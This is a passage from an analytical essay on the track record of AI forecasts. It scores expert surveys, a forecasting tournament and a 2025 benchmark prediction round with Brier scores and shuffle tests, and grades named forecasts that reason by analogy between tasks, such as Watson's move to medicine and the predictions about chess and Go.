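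(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21.

The experts scored 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. But someone who knew only that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, and gave each a probability of 31%, would also have scored 0.21. The experts did no better than this partly because Levermore rounded their forecasts. For example, they gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within three years and a 50% chance within ten. Those answers suggest a probability of more than 20% after five and a half years, but Levermore counted the forecast as 10%, which worsened the experts' score because AI succeeded.

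### Did the experts know which tasks were nearer?

To test whether the experts knew which tasks AI would master first, Levermore gave each task the forecast for a different task, chosen at random. This kept the experts' overall optimism the same, with 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%, but broke the match between forecasts and tasks. If the experts had known only how much AI would achieve, and not which tasks would come first, shuffling would have made no difference on average. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the original 0.21.

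Levermore shuffled only once, however, and the draw happened to be a bad one. A task picked at random has a 10/32 chance of being one that AI achieved, so a 10% forecast attached to it costs on average

(10/32) × 0.81 + (22/32) × 0.01 = 0.26.

The same calculation gives 0.25 for a 50% forecast and 0.56 for the 90% forecast. The average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly 11% of shuffles do at least as well as the experts did. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the experts had a sense of which tasks were nearer.

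This is not evidence that the researchers used analogies to judge which tasks AI would master first. A researcher might have put poker ahead of theorem proving because poker resembled a game that AI already played, because poker programs were improving quickly, or because a colleague was working on one, and the median answers would look the same in each case.

The direction of the experts' errors varied with the type of task. They gave at least even odds to eight tasks, and AI failed to achieve four of them in time: three video game tasks and laundry. Of the six tasks that AI achieved despite a rounded forecast of 10%, five involve producing text or code. Levermore likewise concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The survey took place in the year of AlphaGo's victory, so some respondents may have reasoned from Go to other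 games. If so, the failed video game forecasts were failed analogies between tasks, but the median forecasts don't show how respondents reasoned.

One of the missed forecasts was for Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at stacked blocks. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best players within six years. The game seems well suited to reinforcement learning, since the score shows how good each shot was. The forecast probably failed because no major laboratory seriously tried to build an AI that could win.

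The experts' largest error took longer to appear. They thought AI would not have an even chance of devising and proving theorems fit for top journals until 2066, but it had done at least the proving by 2026. They also expected AI to master laundry 45 years before theorems, but it mastered theorems first.

### Disputes over the grades

Levermore's first version gave the experts a better score, 0.19. Two days later, after readers objected, Levermore changed two grades, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could now explain its moves in computer games. Only the second change affected the score, because the experts had given the StarCraft task a 50% chance, which scores the same either way. With the original grades, only about 3% of shuffles would have matched the experts, instead of 11%.

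Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same 32 tasks and found 11 achievements. The extra one was writing a good high school history essay, and counting it would raise the Brier score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything. Other readers thought the Python task shouldn't count, because the survey question specified how the system had to learn. Leaving it out would lower the score to 0.19 again. The experts had given these disputed tasks a low probability, so they look like better forecasters when AI is graded strictly.

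The wording of the questions also affected the forecasts. The median answer was 10 years for when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song, but 27.5% for the probability that it would do so within 10 years. Levermore scored only forecasts from the first kind of question, which were often more optimistic.

### The same questions in 2022

Katja Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the new respondents did far worse. According to Alexander, AI achieved nine of the tasks earlier than the respondents expected and none on time or late. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

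The count of nine to none is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and none of the median dates was earlier than 2024. A forecast could turn out too late or remain undecided, but it could not yet turn out too early. The size of the errors is better evidence. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT could do five tasks that the respondents had expected to be four to ten years away. They also expected AI to reach the poker standard in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had reached it in 2019.

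Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did. That casts more doubt on the idea that experts know which tasks AI will achieve sooner.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current year. If they always did this, every predicted date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the median shift was three years. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks and found that 15 of the predicted dates had moved later since 2016. The 2016 panel's good total may therefore be partly luck, because "about six years" happened to be a good answer that year.

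### Two other panels

Another group, of 169 people, made forecasts in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later occurred.

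| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

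A third group's forecasts about AI were much more accurate. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of that year. Most of those with experience in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Forecast | Result |
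|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting three, and these forecasters already had a score to start from on every benchmark. A few dozen explained their answers, so this is the only survey here with direct evidence about their reasoning. Some expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified by analogy with other benchmarks, where scores had quickly neared the maximum once they began to climb. The group's forecast was 7 points too high. On Cybench, where the group's forecast was 20 points too low, some people had stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. Two examples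 are too few to rank the methods.

### Watson goes from a quiz show to medicine

Individual forecasts are less systematic than surveys, but the forecasters often give their reasons. In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering system built by IBM, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* That same week, IBM (2011) announced that it would work with Nuance, a speech recognition company, to apply Watson's abilities to diagnosing and treating patients. The companies expected to sell the first products in 18 to 24 months, an estimate that IBM's David Ferrucci repeated to eWeek.

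Medicine looked like a natural next step for Watson after *Jeopardy!*, because both tasks seemed to consist of taking a question in English, searching a vast amount of text and returning the best answer. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* points out that Watson could process ordinary language and make inferences, while journal articles, research databases and patient records were becoming available in computer-readable form. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called health care the company's "moon shot".

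IBM's Watson ran into trouble early, in its work with the medical school of the University of North Carolina. The cancer specialists there had seen Watson on television and "assumed it was an answer machine", according to Advisory Board (2021), which summarises a report by Steve Lohr in The New York Times. STAT's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that Watson was nowhere close to the revolution IBM had advertised, although the company had 7,000 people in its Watson health division. IBM replied that Watson was still on an upward trajectory.

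Recommending medical treatment differs from playing *Jeopardy!* in the features that made Watson's success on the show possible. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one agreed answer, and Watson could practice on thousands of old clues with their answers. Doctors may disagree about the best treatment for a patient, and it can take years to learn whether a treatment worked. A wrong answer on the show costs the player some money, while a wrong treatment can harm a patient. Medicine had plenty of text, but Watson lacked a large supply of medical questions with reliable answers.

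IBM's announcement is also hard to grade because IBM promised a product without specifying that it would be useful, so putting anything on sale by early 2013 would have literally met the promise. It is fairer to judge the announcement by its more interesting claim, that Watson would help doctors diagnose and treat patients, and by that standard it failed.

### How Hofstadter's argument survived chess

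Hofstadter's 1979 forecast is the clearest failure of a shared-difficulty argument. It was one of ten "Questions and Speculations" that he offered as personal opinions and expected to revise. Davis, who read Hofstadter's book when it was new, remembered finding the forecast far-fetched at the time.

Hofstadter revised his view of chess in February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov. He said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. A program could bypass deep thinking, he said, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He no longer considered chess as lofty as music or literature, which he thought required a soul.

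This was an honest response to the evidence, but it shows how a forecaster can keep the general argument after any number of failed forecasts. Each time AI masters a task, the forecaster can decide that the task never needed general intelligence and apply the argument only to the tasks that remain. To measure how often such forecasts come true, one has to score each against the task the forecaster named beforehand.

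### Ten named forecasts

The table below includes a forecast only if it meets three conditions:

- An identifiable person or organisation made it before the outcome was known.
- It relied on a likeness between tasks, or between the abilities they need.
- It came with a date, or with some event that could prove it wrong.

The last condition excludes Ng's one-second rule, OpenAI's hopes for its robot hand and the argument that vision will follow language. The comment about music transcription had no date, so the table uses the market's date. In the 1997 forecast about Go, Hut gave the date and Fotland gave the reason.

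"Late" means AI met the standard, or came close to it, after the date. "Failed" means that the date passed and AI still falls short, or that AI did something the forecaster had ruled out.

| Forecaster | Year | Reasoned from | Target task | Predicted date | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | 1979 | General intelligence | Beating anyone at chess | Not before general intelligence | Deep Blue, 1997 | Failed |
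| Hut and Fotland | 1997 | Human-like thinking | Beating the best at Go | 2097 or later | AlphaGo, 2016 | Failed |
| Hsu | 2007 | Chess | Go | 2017 | AlphaGo, 2016 | On time |
| IBM | 2011 | *Jeopardy!* | Diagnosis and treatment | 2013 | Watson fell far short | Failed |
| Hinton | 2016 | Image recognition | Reading scans better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | True only of some scans | Failed |
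| Musk | 2016 | Supervised freeway driving | Crossing the US without touching the controls | 2017 | Driverless rides came later, in limited areas | Late |
| Ruder | 2018 | Pretraining for vision | Pretraining for language | 2019 | Researchers adopted BERT | On time |
| Commenter on Christiano's bet | 2022 | Programming contests | Easier Olympiad combinatorics | 2024 | Full marks by 2026 | Late |
| Creator of the Manifold market | By 2024 | Speech transcription | Music transcription | 2024 | Still poor on dense songs | Failed |
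| Brooks | 2025 | Lack of touch data | Human-like dexterity in robots | After 2035 | – | Open |

Seven of these forecasts are task analogies whose date has passed. Two came true on time, two came true late, and three failed. Both of the shared-difficulty arguments that we can judge also failed, and Brooks's cannot be judged yet.

Neither success is clear-cut. Hsu expected the wrong method, and Ruder predicted what practitioners would do with a technique that already worked. A strict judge might therefore count none of the seven forecasts as successes. Counting five would require accepting forecasts that came true late and giving Hinton credit for mammograms.

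For comparison, experts in the 2016 survey gave at least even odds to eight tasks, and AI achieved four of them in time. The count of two in seven is lower, but there are too few cases for the difference to mean anything.

### Which features the tasks shared

The next table shows whether the target task matched the source task on four features when each forecaster was writing. None of the seven forecasts goes from software to the physical world, so they provide no test of physical action, and the table omits that feature.

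| Analogy | Training data | Method | Checkable answers | Tolerance of error | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess to Go | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | On time |
| Vision to language | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | On time |
| Programming contests to combinatorics | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Late |
| Supervised to hands-free driving | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Late |
| Photographs to medical scans | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Failed |
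| *Jeopardy!* to medicine | No | Partly | No | No | Failed |
| Speech to music | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |

Three of the analogies have no "No" in their row, and both of the successes are among them. This fits the idea that a task needs every input. But if the two successes had fallen on rows at random, both would have landed among those three with a probability of

(3/7) × (2/6) = 1/7.

The marks are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on evidence that came out after the forecasts. In hindsight, it is easy to see that *Jeopardy!* and medicine differed in how well one can check an answer. In a fair test, someone would fill in the table without knowing the outcomes, but that is hard to arrange for forecasts this famous.

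### Which forecasts people remember

Forecasts usually become famous for being very wrong or impressively right. Gary Hamel's *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) cites Hinton's advice about radiologists as a "typical blunder", but the advice may be well known because it wasn't typical. Nobody would quote a forecast that speech recognition would spread from English to Spanish, even though it would have been right.

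The true success rate could be very different if people remember failures and successes at different rates. Two of the seven task analogies succeeded, so the odds of success are 2 to 5, or 0.4. If people are four times as likely to remember a failure as a success, the true odds are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, a success rate of 62%. If they are four times as likely to remember a success, the true odds are 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1, a success rate of 9%. Nobody has measured this bias or established its direction.

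People who volunteer forecasts are not typical either. jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025 and judged nine of them false or probably false. In eight of the nine, the forecaster expected too much of AI, and the exception was jessicata's own prediction. jessicata warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive. The tournament participants, who answered questions chosen by others, expected too little of AI over much the same period. Someone who looked at only one group could conclude that forecasters always expect too much of AI, or always too little.

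Short-range forecasts also come due before long-range ones made at the same time. If one person in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry by 2021 and another expected it by 2040, only the first forecast has come due. Any list of forecasts checked so far therefore contains too many early dates, which makes forecasts based on analogies look more overoptimistic than they may turn out to be.

### What seven cases can show

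Even without any bias, a table this small would prove very little. For a success rate p observed in n independent cases, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Six successes in twelve cases would give a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 75% for the success rate, and two in seven gives 8% to 64%. The cases also aren't fully independent. For instance, AlphaGo's victory settled two of the ten listed forecasts, proving Hsu right and Hut and Fotland wrong.

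To measure a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, a researcher would need about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96 cases.

The easiest way to collect enough of these forecasts might be to add a question to the next expert survey. Respondents already say when they expect AI to master each task. If they also named the task AI has already mastered that most resembles it, researchers could eventually compare the accuracy of forecasts that relied on a close resemblance with that of forecasts that did not.
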